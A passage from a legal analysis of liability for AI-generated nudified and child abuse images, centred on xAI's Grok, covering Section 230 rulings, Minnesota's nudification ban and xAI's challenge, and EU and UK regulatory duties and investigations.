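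On X, immunity also depends on who posted the image. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'*, explains that X has its strongest claim to immunity when someone makes an image with an outside tool and uploads it. Villanueva was writing about Grok's answers to questions about viral videos, but the distinction also applies to images. When Grok's account replies with an image, xAI generated it and X published it, and no outside user supplied the finished image.

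### What courts said in 2025 and 2026

As of early December 2026, no court was publicly known to have decided whether Section 230 covers a sexual image generated by a model. The closest ruling, *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), concerns investment fraud. People who had lost money on Chinese penny stocks alleged that scammers used Meta's AI advertising tool to write and illustrate their ads. A federal judge in San Francisco refused to dismiss the claims under Section 230, reasoning that the scammers had inspired the text but the words the tool added were "still the creation of Meta".

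On the same day, the same judge dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a case about a similar scam, because the plaintiffs complained mainly that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads. Eric Goldman, a law professor who generally defends Section 230, compares the two cases in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026). He accepts that *Bouck* can be read to deny immunity to newly generated material. The reasoning in *Bouck* applies to a generated abuse image at least as well as to the ads, because the scammers already had a fraudulent message before they opened the tool.

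*Bouck* also touches on the unsettled question of whether a company knows about content that only its software has scanned. Meta argued that no human had reviewed the ads. The judge was not persuaded, because Meta had chosen to use software for the review. Goldman calls this reasoning superficial, and he has a point, because the judge did not explain when a software scan should count as a company's knowledge. Even so, victims of generated images will cite the passage.

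The ruling has limited weight because, as Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes, the judge had to assume that the allegations were true, and other courts need not follow him. In June he dismissed *Bouck* after all, under a securities statute, because the plaintiffs had turned their case into a securities claim by tying Meta to the false statements. Still, Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to grant immunity at this early stage when AI tools allegedly contributed to the content. Courts have treated older kinds of compilation similarly. Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026) reports that a court held the data broker LiveRamp to be the provider of dossiers it had assembled about people.

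Character Technologies, the chatbot company sued in *Garcia*, did not rely on Section 230. A policy researcher quoted by Fortune (2025) took this as a sign that such companies doubt the defence would work.

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (opinion by Judge Nguyen, 2026) that a company that loses a Section 230 argument at the outset can't appeal immediately. This applies to the California cases against xAI. If the trial judge rejects immunity, xAI will normally have to hand over internal documents and go through the rest of the case before an appeals court reviews that decision. Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that this will burden small services as well as large ones. The documents may be more useful to the people depicted than the ruling, since most of their claims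 depend on what the company knew.

### Exceptions to the immunity

Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, and it specifically lists the chapters on obscenity and the sexual exploitation of children. A federal prosecutor can therefore charge a provider under any CSAM or obscenity statute without first proving that it helped create the image.

State prosecutors have no such general exception. States may enforce laws consistent with Section 230, but not ones that would punish a service for other people's information. If a generated image counted as the user's information, Section 230 could block many state charges and the Virginia and Oregon lawsuits. But a federal judge rejected X's argument that Section 230 overrides a Minnesota law on election deepfakes, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

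Victims who sue under the CSAM statutes have argued that their claims enforce federal criminal law and therefore fall under Section 230's criminal exception. Courts have mostly disagreed, holding that the exception covers prosecutions but not civil suits over the same crimes. Goldman's *A Roundup of Recent Section 230 Decisions Involving Sex Abuse or CSAM* collects several examples from 2025. In one, five people alleged that Meta or Snap had left abuse images of them online after repeated notices. The judge held that the companies could have avoided possessing the images only by screening user uploads, which is a publisher's function.

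The main exception is a long-running Alabama case against Pornhub. One judge denied immunity because the site had made thumbnails and edited tags for abuse videos, and because he regarded CSAM as contraband rather than information. Other courts have rejected the contraband theory. The reasoning about thumbnails and tags would help victims of generated images more, since making the whole picture is a much larger contribution than making a thumbnail.

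Congress added an exception for sex trafficking in 2018, which helps explain why the teenagers suing xAI included a trafficking claim. But the Ninth Circuit held in *Does v. Reddit* (2022) that the exception applies only if the defendant's own conduct amounts to criminal trafficking, which generally requires actual knowledge. If xAI had immunity, the teenagers would therefore lose the claim's main advantage, the lower "should have known" standard.

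### *Amy v. Apple*

In July 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed *Amy v. Apple* with prejudice, a ruling that shows how much Section 230 protects a company that stores abuse images. The plaintiffs were victims who alleged that people had kept and shared images of them through Apple's iCloud storage service. Apple had developed NeuralHash, a tool to detect known abuse images, then abandoned it. The plaintiffs argued that the lack of any detection was a design defect, and cited internal text messages as evidence that Apple knew what some customers were storing.

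The judge held that the claims treated Apple as a publisher, regardless of how the plaintiffs labelled them, because a tool that detects abuse images has to review what users upload. Apple's general knowledge of such images made no difference. *Doe v. Twitter* (2025) did not help the plaintiffs. In that case, the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim that Twitter made it too hard to report abuse images, because a company can fix a reporting button without monitoring posts. Apple also had no duty to report to NCMEC images that it had never identified.

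Two more of the judge's reasons could hurt an AI company. She noted that the plaintiffs did not accuse Apple of creating harmful content of its own, as Snap had with its speed feature, or of modifying the abuse images on its servers (Goldman, 2026, *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM*). The people suing xAI make both accusations. Apple could have prevented the harm only by searching its customers' files, whereas an AI company can prevent it by not generating the image.

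The judge was unhappy with the result, calling the victims "collateral damage of our ineffective legal landscape" and urging lawmakers to require detection if they wanted it. Goldman replies that she gave too little weight to encryption, which protects everyone's files from criminals and governments. That objection has less force against checks on a hosted generator, because the provider has to process the request anyway. Goldman expected the case to go to the Ninth Circuit.

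### Are code and model weights speech?

If Section 230 does not apply, a developer can still raise a First Amendment defence, first by arguing that publishing a model is itself speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because the order targeted what the program did. Under that test, a restriction must serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and must not burden much more speech than necessary.

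Model weights look less like speech than source code does, because they are billions of numbers produced by training, and no programmer can read them as a message. However, researchers publish and study weights, and a court might protect that exchange. Even then, a ban on supplying models optimised for abuse images would probably survive intermediate scrutiny, because it targets a function with almost no lawful use. Holding everyone who releases a general-purpose model liable for damages would be much harder to defend.

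### Is a generated picture speech, and whose?

The second version of the free-speech argument is that a model's output is itself protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the judge said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. The company had not persuaded her that a language model's words are expressive merely because they are words. However, she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech.

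Pictures may get more protection than a chatbot's conversation. Someone who asks a model to draw a scene they describe is using a tool to express an idea, much as a photographer does, and the company can invoke that person's rights. xAI made this argument against Minnesota's nudification law, calling it a ban on "the tools of visual expression", as quoted by CBS News. In October the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during the lawsuit, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

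A company could instead claim the output as its own speech, because it chose the training data and wrote the instructions. This is risky, because a company's own speech is hard to describe as information "provided by another" under Section 230. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit used that logic to deny immunity for recommending videos. Other judges have replied that a publisher's choice of what to carry can be both its own expression and a publication of someone else's content. That argument works for a feed of videos that other people made, but badly for a picture that did not exist until the model made it.

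### Speech outside the First Amendment

Many abuse images are unprotected regardless of whose speech they are. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, and *Free Speech Coalition* left the ban on altered images of real children in place. The First Amendment also does not protect speech integral to criminal conduct. The Supreme Court applied this rule to a union's picketing in *Giboney v. Empire Storage* (1949) and cited that decision in *Ferber*. The rule would cover a seller who advertises a model as a way to make illegal abuse images, but not an engineer who publishes a general paper on training image models.

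Even when an image is not protected speech, a developer can argue that a harsh liability rule would suppress lawful images. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what the books contained. The Court feared that booksellers would stock only books they had read. A developer facing strict liability for every illegal image could similarly argue that it would have to block lawful art too.

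This is a serious argument against liability without fault, particularly for obscene images that show no real child, where a jury's view of the picture decides whether it is lawful. It is weaker against a claim for negligently sexualising a real child's photograph, because a hosted generator produces the picture itself, unlike a bookseller who stocks what others wrote. A rule that made companies refuse to undress children in photographs would also suppress very little lawful expression.

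### Is a generator a host under EU law?

The EU's Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms, also protects services that store other people's information, but on stricter terms. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for illegal content that a user stored if the host does not actually know about it. For damages claims, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it finds out, it must promptly remove or block the content. Courts can still order the host to stop or prevent an infringement.

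Apple could keep its American immunity even if it knew what some of its customers were storing. Under Article 6, it would lose protection for particular illegal files once it knew about them, unless it acted quickly. But the European exemption is broader in one way, because it covers criminal liability. Another article of the Act prevents governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store, so a host may escape liability because it didn't look for illegal files.

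Article 6 applies to storing "information provided by a recipient of the service". A generated picture does not fit those words well, because the user provides only the prompt and perhaps a photograph, and the provider produces the rest. A company could claim the exemption for uploaded photographs, and arguably for a gallery where users keep their finished pictures, but the exemption would not cover generating those pictures. The EU's Court of Justice has long denied the exemption to services that take an active role that gives them knowledge of, or control over, the content. A model repository that stores files uploaded by others fits Article 6 much better.

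The Munich Regional Court in Germany issued a temporary order requiring Google to stop showing AI summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams, according to an article in Techdirt's *liability* archive. The court held that the summaries were Google's own content, not a list of search results, because the software had drawn connections found in none of its sources. The order concerned text, but this reasoning applies even more clearly to a picture of something that never happened.

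Article 6 may not matter for pictures of real people. In *Russmedia* (2025), someone had posted a fake advertisement that used a woman's photographs and presented her as a sex worker. The Court of Justice held that the website could not use the hosting exemption to escape its duties under the GDPR. The Amsterdam order against xAI also relied on the GDPR. A victim in Europe can therefore often avoid the argument over hosting by suing over the use of her personal data.

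### Bills to remove the immunity

In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. The bill would have removed immunity from civil claims and criminal charges involving a service's use or provision of generative AI. Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent that December, but Senator Ted Cruz objected, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

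If judges continue in the direction of *Bouck*, such a law would change less for victims than its title suggests, though it would spare them a long argument over who created the picture. It would matter more to state prosecutors, who could bring charges without first winning that argument. The drawback is its breadth. Many services now use generative AI for minor tasks such as summarising posts, and companies would dispute which claims "involve" it.

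A bipartisan bill would repeal Section 230 after two years, to push technology companies into negotiating a replacement. An analysis for the California Assembly mentions the bill with approval. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that either house of Congress had passed it. Repeal would expose ordinary websites to lawsuits over their users' posts, so it would be a very indirect way to deal with companies whose own models make the images.

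The Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, argues that generative AI should not be given immunity in the first place, because an industry with early legal protection becomes powerful enough to stop Congress from correcting the mistake. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, prefers narrower laws. At a hearing in March 2026, transcribed by Tech Policy Press, he cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act as proof that Congress can act against intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without changing Section 230. That Act requires platforms to remove such images after a victim complains, but it gives victims no right to sue the company whose model made them.

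## Bans on offering systems that undress people or generate abuse images

Criminal charges and damages claims both depend on a company's connection to a particular image, so someone has to show what the company knew, how careless it was or who created the image. Some legislatures have started to avoid those questions by banning the service instead. Under such a ban, a provider breaks the law by offering the public a system that undresses people, even if it did not intend to help a particular user or know about them. The British generator offence also targets tools, but only those made for producing child abuse images. The newer bans can cover general-purpose systems too, and they differ most in how they treat a company that tried to prevent misuse and failed.

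### Minnesota's law

Minnesota enacted its ban in May 2026, with 197 legislators in favour and one against, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). At a committee hearing in February, a woman testified that a man she had trusted for over 20 years took a family photograph from her private Facebook account and used it to make pornographic images and videos of her. He had done the same to more than 80 other women. Laws against publishing such images do little for someone who doesn't know the images exist.

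The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* applies to anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service. It bars them from letting a user access, download or use the service to "nudify" a picture or video, and from nudifying one on a user's behalf. It also bars anyone from advertising or promoting such a service.

To nudify means to alter or generate a picture so that it shows an intimate part not shown in an original picture of an identifiable person. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the intimate part belongs to that identifiable person. The state's law on sex crimes defines "intimate part" to include the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast of any human being, which is broader than most people's idea of nudity. The law does not cover fully synthetic CSAM, because a child who does not exist is not an identifiable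 person.

The law exempts only software that requires "technical skill", which it defines as a human creator's substantial use of individual technological or artistic skill and judgment in shaping the result. This protects traditional photo editing, where someone has to paint or assemble the fake by hand. Many photo editors now also have AI features that need only a typed request, which the exemption probably doesn't cover.

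The law has no exception for people who consent, or for satire or medicine. It also doesn't require proof that the provider knew about the picture, and it gives no defence to a provider that took precautions.

The person depicted can sue for up to three times their actual losses, including mental anguish, plus punitive damages, legal costs and a court order. They can sue in Minnesota if either they or the provider resides there, but the US Constitution limits a state court's power over companies with few ties to the state. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the money goes to services for crime victims.

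At the maximum penalty of $500,000 per violation, a thousand violations would cost $500 million. According to the state, SpaceX has set aside more than $500 million for possible losses in lawsuits over Grok and other matters.

### Is the ban too broad?

xAI sued the attorney general on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it violates the First Amendment. The state set out its answers in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

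xAI complains that the law covers pictures with no real nudity in them, such as people in swimwear. Gizmodo describes one of its examples, a generated picture of two well-known politicians as sumo wrestlers. The state replies that the law protects people's choice of how much of their bodies to show. A competitive swimmer chooses to appear in tight trunks, it argues, but someone photographed in a suit does not. That is a reasonable account of why undressing someone in a picture is offensive, but it is hard to see why a politician's bare chest should carry the same maximum penalty as a pornographic fake.

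The state also claims that the law exempts all parody, because no reasonable person would take a parody as fact. But the statute's test concerns only the bodies, and viewers may know that two politicians never wrestled and still believe that the realistic bodies in the picture are theirs. The state adds that a satirist can make the same picture by hand in Photoshop, but most of Grok's users don't have the skill to do that.

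The law's most serious weakness is that it has no exception for consent. An adult may want an edited nude of herself, and a surgeon may want to show a consenting patient what a breast reconstruction could look like. The state argues that a consenting adult can take a nude photograph instead. That works in the first case but not for the patient, because a photograph can't show the result of surgery she hasn't had yet.

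Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) argues that Minnesota's legislature ignored existing guidance from the state's highest court when it wrote the nudification law. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the court upheld the state's law against sharing intimate images without consent, even under the strictest constitutional test, relying on its narrow wording. That law punishes people who intentionally share an image when they know, or should know, that the person in it does not consent, and it has exceptions for purposes such as medicine and matters of public interest. The nudification law has none of these limits.

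Some of the law's early supporters also changed their minds. In February the ACLU of Minnesota backed an early version of the bill in *HF 1606* (2026), saying it would prohibit access to harmful technology. By the end of July, the group was arguing that the final version failed to balance free speech against the rights of the people depicted.

Critics also object that the ban covers any image service that a user can get to undress someone, including one with thousands of ordinary uses, and not just dedicated nudification apps. The state answers convincingly that the law does not stop anyone from restoring family photographs or making colouring pages, and that xAI has admitted it can switch off nudification selectively. A ban limited to dedicated apps would also not have covered Grok.

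The objection to liability without fault is harder to answer. The state mainly replies that xAI can clearly identify misuse, since it has suspended many accounts and sent many reports to NCMEC. That may be fair to xAI, but it doesn't address the case of a company whose excellent safeguards fail once in 100,000 attempts and which faces the same maximum penalty for that one picture.

### Tool or speech?

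The state would prefer that the court not consider these objections. It argues that xAI has no free-speech right at stake, because providing an image tool is conduct and only the users express anything. It also argues that xAI cannot argue on those users' behalf, because xAI bans nudification and has sued people for it, so its interests are opposed to theirs.

The second argument is clever but incomplete. xAI opposes users who undress strangers, but it says it wants to serve satirists and people editing their own pictures, and the ban also blocks their lawful images. The first argument has better support. Courts have upheld limits on computer code because of what the code does, as the Second Circuit did with DVD-unlocking software. The state also cites a 2026 ruling that code for 3D-printed guns was not expressive.

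If the court treats the law as a limit on speech, it must then decide which test to apply. The state says the law is content-neutral and needs to pass only intermediate scrutiny. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which the state must use the least restrictive means that would work. xAI seems to have the better argument, because a court has to look at what a picture shows to tell whether an edit breaks the law, which may allow software to add a hat to a picture of a man but not to bare his chest.

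Under strict scrutiny, the state would have to explain why existing laws against spreading intimate images aren't enough. The state compares relying on them to setting out buckets in a flooding room without fixing the leak. Those laws help only after someone has found an image, and legislators heard evidence that more than half of victims don't know who made the image. These are good reasons to regulate the tool, but they don't explain why the regulation needed to cover people who consent.

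Section 230, the federal immunity for information that others provide, has not been a main issue so far. The nudification law expressly leaves that immunity intact, and the state's brief is about urgency and the First Amendment. But the state may have made a later Section 230 defence easier. To argue that xAI isn't speaking, it told the court that Grok's image tool only helps users generate content, which is much what a company claiming immunity would say. The state could plausibly answer that a company can help create a picture without expressing anything through it, but it would have to explain the difference carefully.

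### The rulings on Minnesota's ban

Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July to block the law before it took effect. On 4 September he refused a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked it during the lawsuit. MLex (2026) reports that he did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. He ruled against xAI because it had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment could not put right.

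xAI's delay in suing counted heavily against it. The governor had signed the law on 7 May, and Frank reasoned that a company that feared irreparable harm would not have waited almost three months. He also found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", since xAI did not dispute Minnesota's interest in curbing these images.

Techdirt finds this view of the harm odd, given that any single use could cost xAI $500,000. There was a delay, but it is weak evidence of whether lawful users lose anything while the ban is in force. Judges have often treated even a short loss of free-speech rights as irreparable harm. But the state cited a 2026 decision by the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, that required challengers to prove irreparable harm separately even in First Amendment cases.

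The US Justice Department had filed a statement in the case on 18 August. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* explains that the department took no position on the injunction but argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law. According to Gizmodo, it also warned that differing state rules could hold back the AI industry. Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026), relaying Politico, adds that the department largely supported xAI's free-speech arguments and relied on an executive order from President Trump against state AI regulation. The free-speech arguments matter most, because states may generally go further than federal law unless Congress has stopped them, and a president can't repeal a state statute by executive order.

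xAI appealed. Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, reported on 9 September that Frank had also refused to suspend the law in the meantime. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit did what he would not and granted xAI an injunction while the appeal continues. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Appeals courts usually consider a challenger's chance of winning before they grant such an order, so it is a bad sign for the state. But the judges may have disagreed with Frank only about the urgency, and the order does not strike the law down.

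The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* of 31 July may not protect other companies, because it describes xAI as asking the court to stop enforcement "against xAI". The attorney general is the only defendant, so the injunction probably would not stop a private lawsuit by someone whose picture a service had nudified either.

The law had an effect before the September ruling. xAI had told the court that it would have to restrict Grok's image editing once the law took effect, and Ticong (2026) reported in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* that Grok did change in Minnesota. According to MPR News, xAI said in its appeal that its image tool has "rigorous protections" against sexualised pictures of real people. If those protections work as well as xAI claims, it should face few penalties under the law. xAI would reply that no protection works every time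 and that the law punishes each failure.

### Comparable laws in other states

Other states have been more cautious. A 2025 California law, AB 621, lets people sue those who knowingly or recklessly help others to spread sexual deepfakes. It also presumes that businesses that keep deepfake pornography sites running are liable if they continue to serve such a site after receiving evidence of what it does. A general image service that fails despite its precautions faces much less legal risk in California than in Minnesota.

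Since September 2025, Texas has required commercial sites that offer the public a tool for making sexual AI images to verify that the user is an adult and that the person whose picture goes into the tool is an adult who has consented. Under a rule like this, an adult could still edit pictures of herself, but the site has to collect proof of age and consent from people who may never have visited it.

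### The European Union's prohibition

The EU's AI Act bans a short list of practices outright, such as using AI to manipulate people in harmful ways. The original 2024 list did not mention nudification or CSAM. After the Grok scandal, the European Parliament and the member states' governments both proposed adding them in a package of amendments that mainly delays and simplifies other parts of the Act. Their negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026.

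The agreed ban covers AI systems that generate CSAM, as well as systems that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexual activity, without that person's consent. A company may not put a system on the European market if the system is meant for making such material or lacks reasonable safety measures to prevent people from making it. Businesses also may not use a system to make such material.

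The negotiators announced these terms while the agreement still needed formal votes in both institutions. The details depend on the adopted text, so a company should check its exact wording, especially on what counts as a reasonable measure.

The second part of the ban matters most for general-purpose systems. Their makers did not build them for nudification, so they would usually not be liable under the British generator offence, but the European ban also requires them to have tried to prevent it. The reference to consent avoids the objection that has caused Minnesota so much trouble, although a company that allows consensual edits needs some way to tell whether the person shown agreed.

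The negotiators gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply. Under the AI Act's existing rules, the fine for a prohibited practice can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. The Act lets the person depicted complain to the authorities but does not give her a right to damages, so she would have to sue for them under data protection or national law.

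### The British offence

The UK statute that created the abuse-image generator offence also made it a crime to supply a nudification tool. Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* describes the nudification offence as making or supplying "purported intimate image generators". A purported intimate image looks like a photograph of a real person in an intimate state, for example naked or in underwear, but isn't one. Parliament had already made it a crime in 2025 to create such an image of an adult without consent. The 2025 offence applies to the user who makes the image, and the new one applies to whoever provides the tool.

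Tools for making sexual images of children fall under the separate generator offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The nudification offence took effect first, so for now adults have more protection against purpose-built tools than children do.

Under the nudification offence, a tool's purpose depends on what a reasonable person would think it is, so a supplier can't avoid liability by calling a product a virtual fitting room if everything about it suggests undressing strangers. Suppliers who took all reasonable steps have a defence, so whether they are guilty can depend on the quality of their safeguards.

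The same Act also makes companies easier to convict. Wiggin explains that a business can now be criminally liable for any offence that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, whereas the rule previously covered only certain economic crimes. A company whose head of product knowingly launches a nudification feature could struggle to present this as one employee's misconduct. Wiggin also mentions a separate offence of supplying an AI chatbot that produces certain banned content, which could matter for a chatbot like Grok that also generates images.

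### A general image editor whose filter sometimes fails

Suppose a company runs an online photo editor for ordinary uses such as removing backgrounds. In one year, users try 10,000 times to use it to undress someone in a photo. The company's filter stops 9,990 attempts, and the other ten produce realistic nude pictures of adults who did not consent. The table assumes each law is in force and applies to the company.

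| | Minnesota | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the service nudify an identifiable person? | Did the system have reasonable safety measures? | Would a reasonable person think the tool is for nudification? |
| Does a good filter help? | Only by reducing the number of violations and perhaps the penalty | Yes, it can prevent a breach | Yes, as a defence if the company took all reasonable steps |
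| Likely result | Up to $5 million in penalties, plus claims by ten people | Probably no breach | Probably no offence |

In Minnesota, the company's best argument could be that a service blocking 99.9 percent of attempts does not "allow" the rest, any more than a shop allows the thefts its guards fail to stop. A court that wanted to avoid striking down the law under the First Amendment might accept this reading. But the law separately forbids nudifying a picture on behalf of a user, and that prohibition does not use the word "allow". It closely fits an online editor, which makes the picture on the company's own servers.

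The European and British results depend on what the company does next. If it learns how users produced the ten pictures and closes the gap within days, its measures still look reasonable. If it leaves the gap open for months because a stricter filter would annoy paying customers, a European regulator could find that the system no longer has reasonable safety measures. In Britain, the company would lose the defence, but prosecutors would still have to show that a reasonable person would consider the editor a nudification tool. That becomes easier if the company starts advertising what the gap makes possible.

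## Duties to assess risk and build in safeguards

The company whose photo editor's filter failed ten times in 10,000 attempts could owe Minnesota up to $5 million. Under a statutory duty of care, by contrast, a regulator would look mainly at how the company had prepared. The company must have assessed in advance how people could misuse the editor, taken measures in proportion to that risk, and kept records that let someone else check its reasoning. If it did all this, it can comply even though some abuse occurred, but if it never assessed the risk, it breaks the law whether or not anyone has found an illegal picture.

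The duty to assess risk and build in safeguards comes from workplace safety law, which has required British employers since 1974 to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". It resembles the duty of care in common-law negligence, but a regulator enforces it, and the victim gets none of the fine.

### The UK's Online Safety Act

Part 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) imposes what the official commentary calls "duties of care" on search services and on user-to-user services, which let people see what other users post. Since March 2025 these services have had to assess the risk of illegal content, and they must do so again before any significant change to their design. They must then take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering CSAM and intimate image abuse, and remove such material swiftly once they know about it. Whether a measure is proportionate depends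 on the risks they found and on the provider's size and capacity.

Ofcom, the regulator, publishes codes of practice that list suitable measures. A provider that adopts them counts as complying, and one that uses other measures must record how they meet the duty. In November 2026 Ofcom announced tougher measures against CSAM, including AI-generated material, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026). Ofcom presented them as new rules, while IBTimes UK calls them proposals. Both descriptions can be right, since a new code must go to Parliament before it takes effect.

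### Ofcom's investigation of X

Ofcom contacted X about Grok on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. It suspected that X's Irish company had failed to assess the risks properly, to protect users from illegal images, and to protect children from pornography (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to order internet providers to block a site.

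Letting users publicly edit strangers' photographs looks like a significant change that requires a new risk assessment. A proper assessment dated before the launch would help X a great deal, but X has not said publicly whether it did one.

In February Ofcom announced that its researchers would carry out a behavioural audit of X and Grok using accounts and devices that Ofcom manages, according to Digital Policy Alert. In October it set aside the part of the case about children's access to pornography. It had found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see age-restricted pornography. X fixed this fault, which was not directly related to Grok. The part about illegal content continues. By early December 2026, Ofcom had announced neither a fine over Grok nor the provisional notice that has to come before any finding against X.

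Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, defended the regulator's pace in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He told MPs that Ofcom had to write codes before it could measure companies against them, and that Meta had sued it three times. He said of what Grok had done, "Until we got into the investigation, we did not know". That is a fair excuse for Ofcom, but it suggests a weakness in the system, because companies are supposed to identify such risks before anyone gets hurt.

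### The gap for chatbots

Ofcom (2026) explained in February that a chatbot is exempt from the Online Safety Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it generally covers a generated picture only if the picture is pornographic or other users can see it.

Images posted by Grok's public account on X fall under the illegal-content duties, but the same images made privately on Grok's own website do not. Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there. It could only consider whether the site had proper age checks for pornography. Those checks protect children from seeing sexual images but do nothing for a child who appears in one. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, can act more broadly. Its separate investigation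 covers xAI as well as X, and includes how Grok was developed.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act through regulations, under a new section 216A. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) explains that the regulations could give AI services duties like those of social networks, including a duty to report child sexual abuse material. They could also cover foreign services that people in the UK can use, if there is a material risk of significant harm to those users.

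On 18 March the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred regulatory duties, and MPs rejected the offence in April, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*. The law firm Wiggin still describes such an offence as part of the Act, but Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) lists none and concludes that the Act "only lays the groundwork" for regulating AI services.

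The gap apparently remained in October, when *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026), listed only user-to-user and search services as covered. Even with regulations in place, the power extends only to internet services, so it does not cover a model running offline on someone's laptop.

Critics also object to the discretion the power gives ministers, who could amend any provision of the Online Safety Act, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms*. The government replies that ministers can use it only to reduce harm from illegal AI content and serious listed offences, and that both Houses must approve the regulations. But Parliament can only accept or reject such regulations as a whole, so a badly drafted duty would be hard to correct.

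### The EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives extra duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Articles 34 and 35 require them to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm to people's wellbeing. They must do this every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Independent auditors check their work, and fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) identifies Articles 34 and 35 as the basis of the Grok case.

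On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether it had submitted a separate report before doing so (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The case was still pending in early December, and X had received no fine over Grok.

Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. In one, X called the spread of CSAM a "low risk item" because it considered its controls adequate. That rating would not prove a breach if X had good evidence that its controls were adequate, but leaving Grok out is much harder to defend. X could argue that Grok was a different company's product. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service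 or a related system, which X also has to assess. Her conclusion is more convincing for the Grok account that posts on X than for the standalone website.

The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025 for other breaches. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, mention X's blue checkmarks, which regulators said could expose users to scams. The Commission has since extended the large-service rules to ChatGPT, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*, so an AI company can have these duties without owning a social network.

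### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act imposes risk duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", even if someone else runs the service. The Act presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must evaluate the model (including through adversarial testing), reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

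Many image models are far too small to meet that threshold. Stability AI reported that training an early version of Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 hours on A100 chips. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion calculations a second, so training used no more than 1.7 × 10²³ calculations, about a sixtieth of the threshold. The Commission can designate smaller models, but a company may still have these duties for its chatbot and not for the image generator attached to it.

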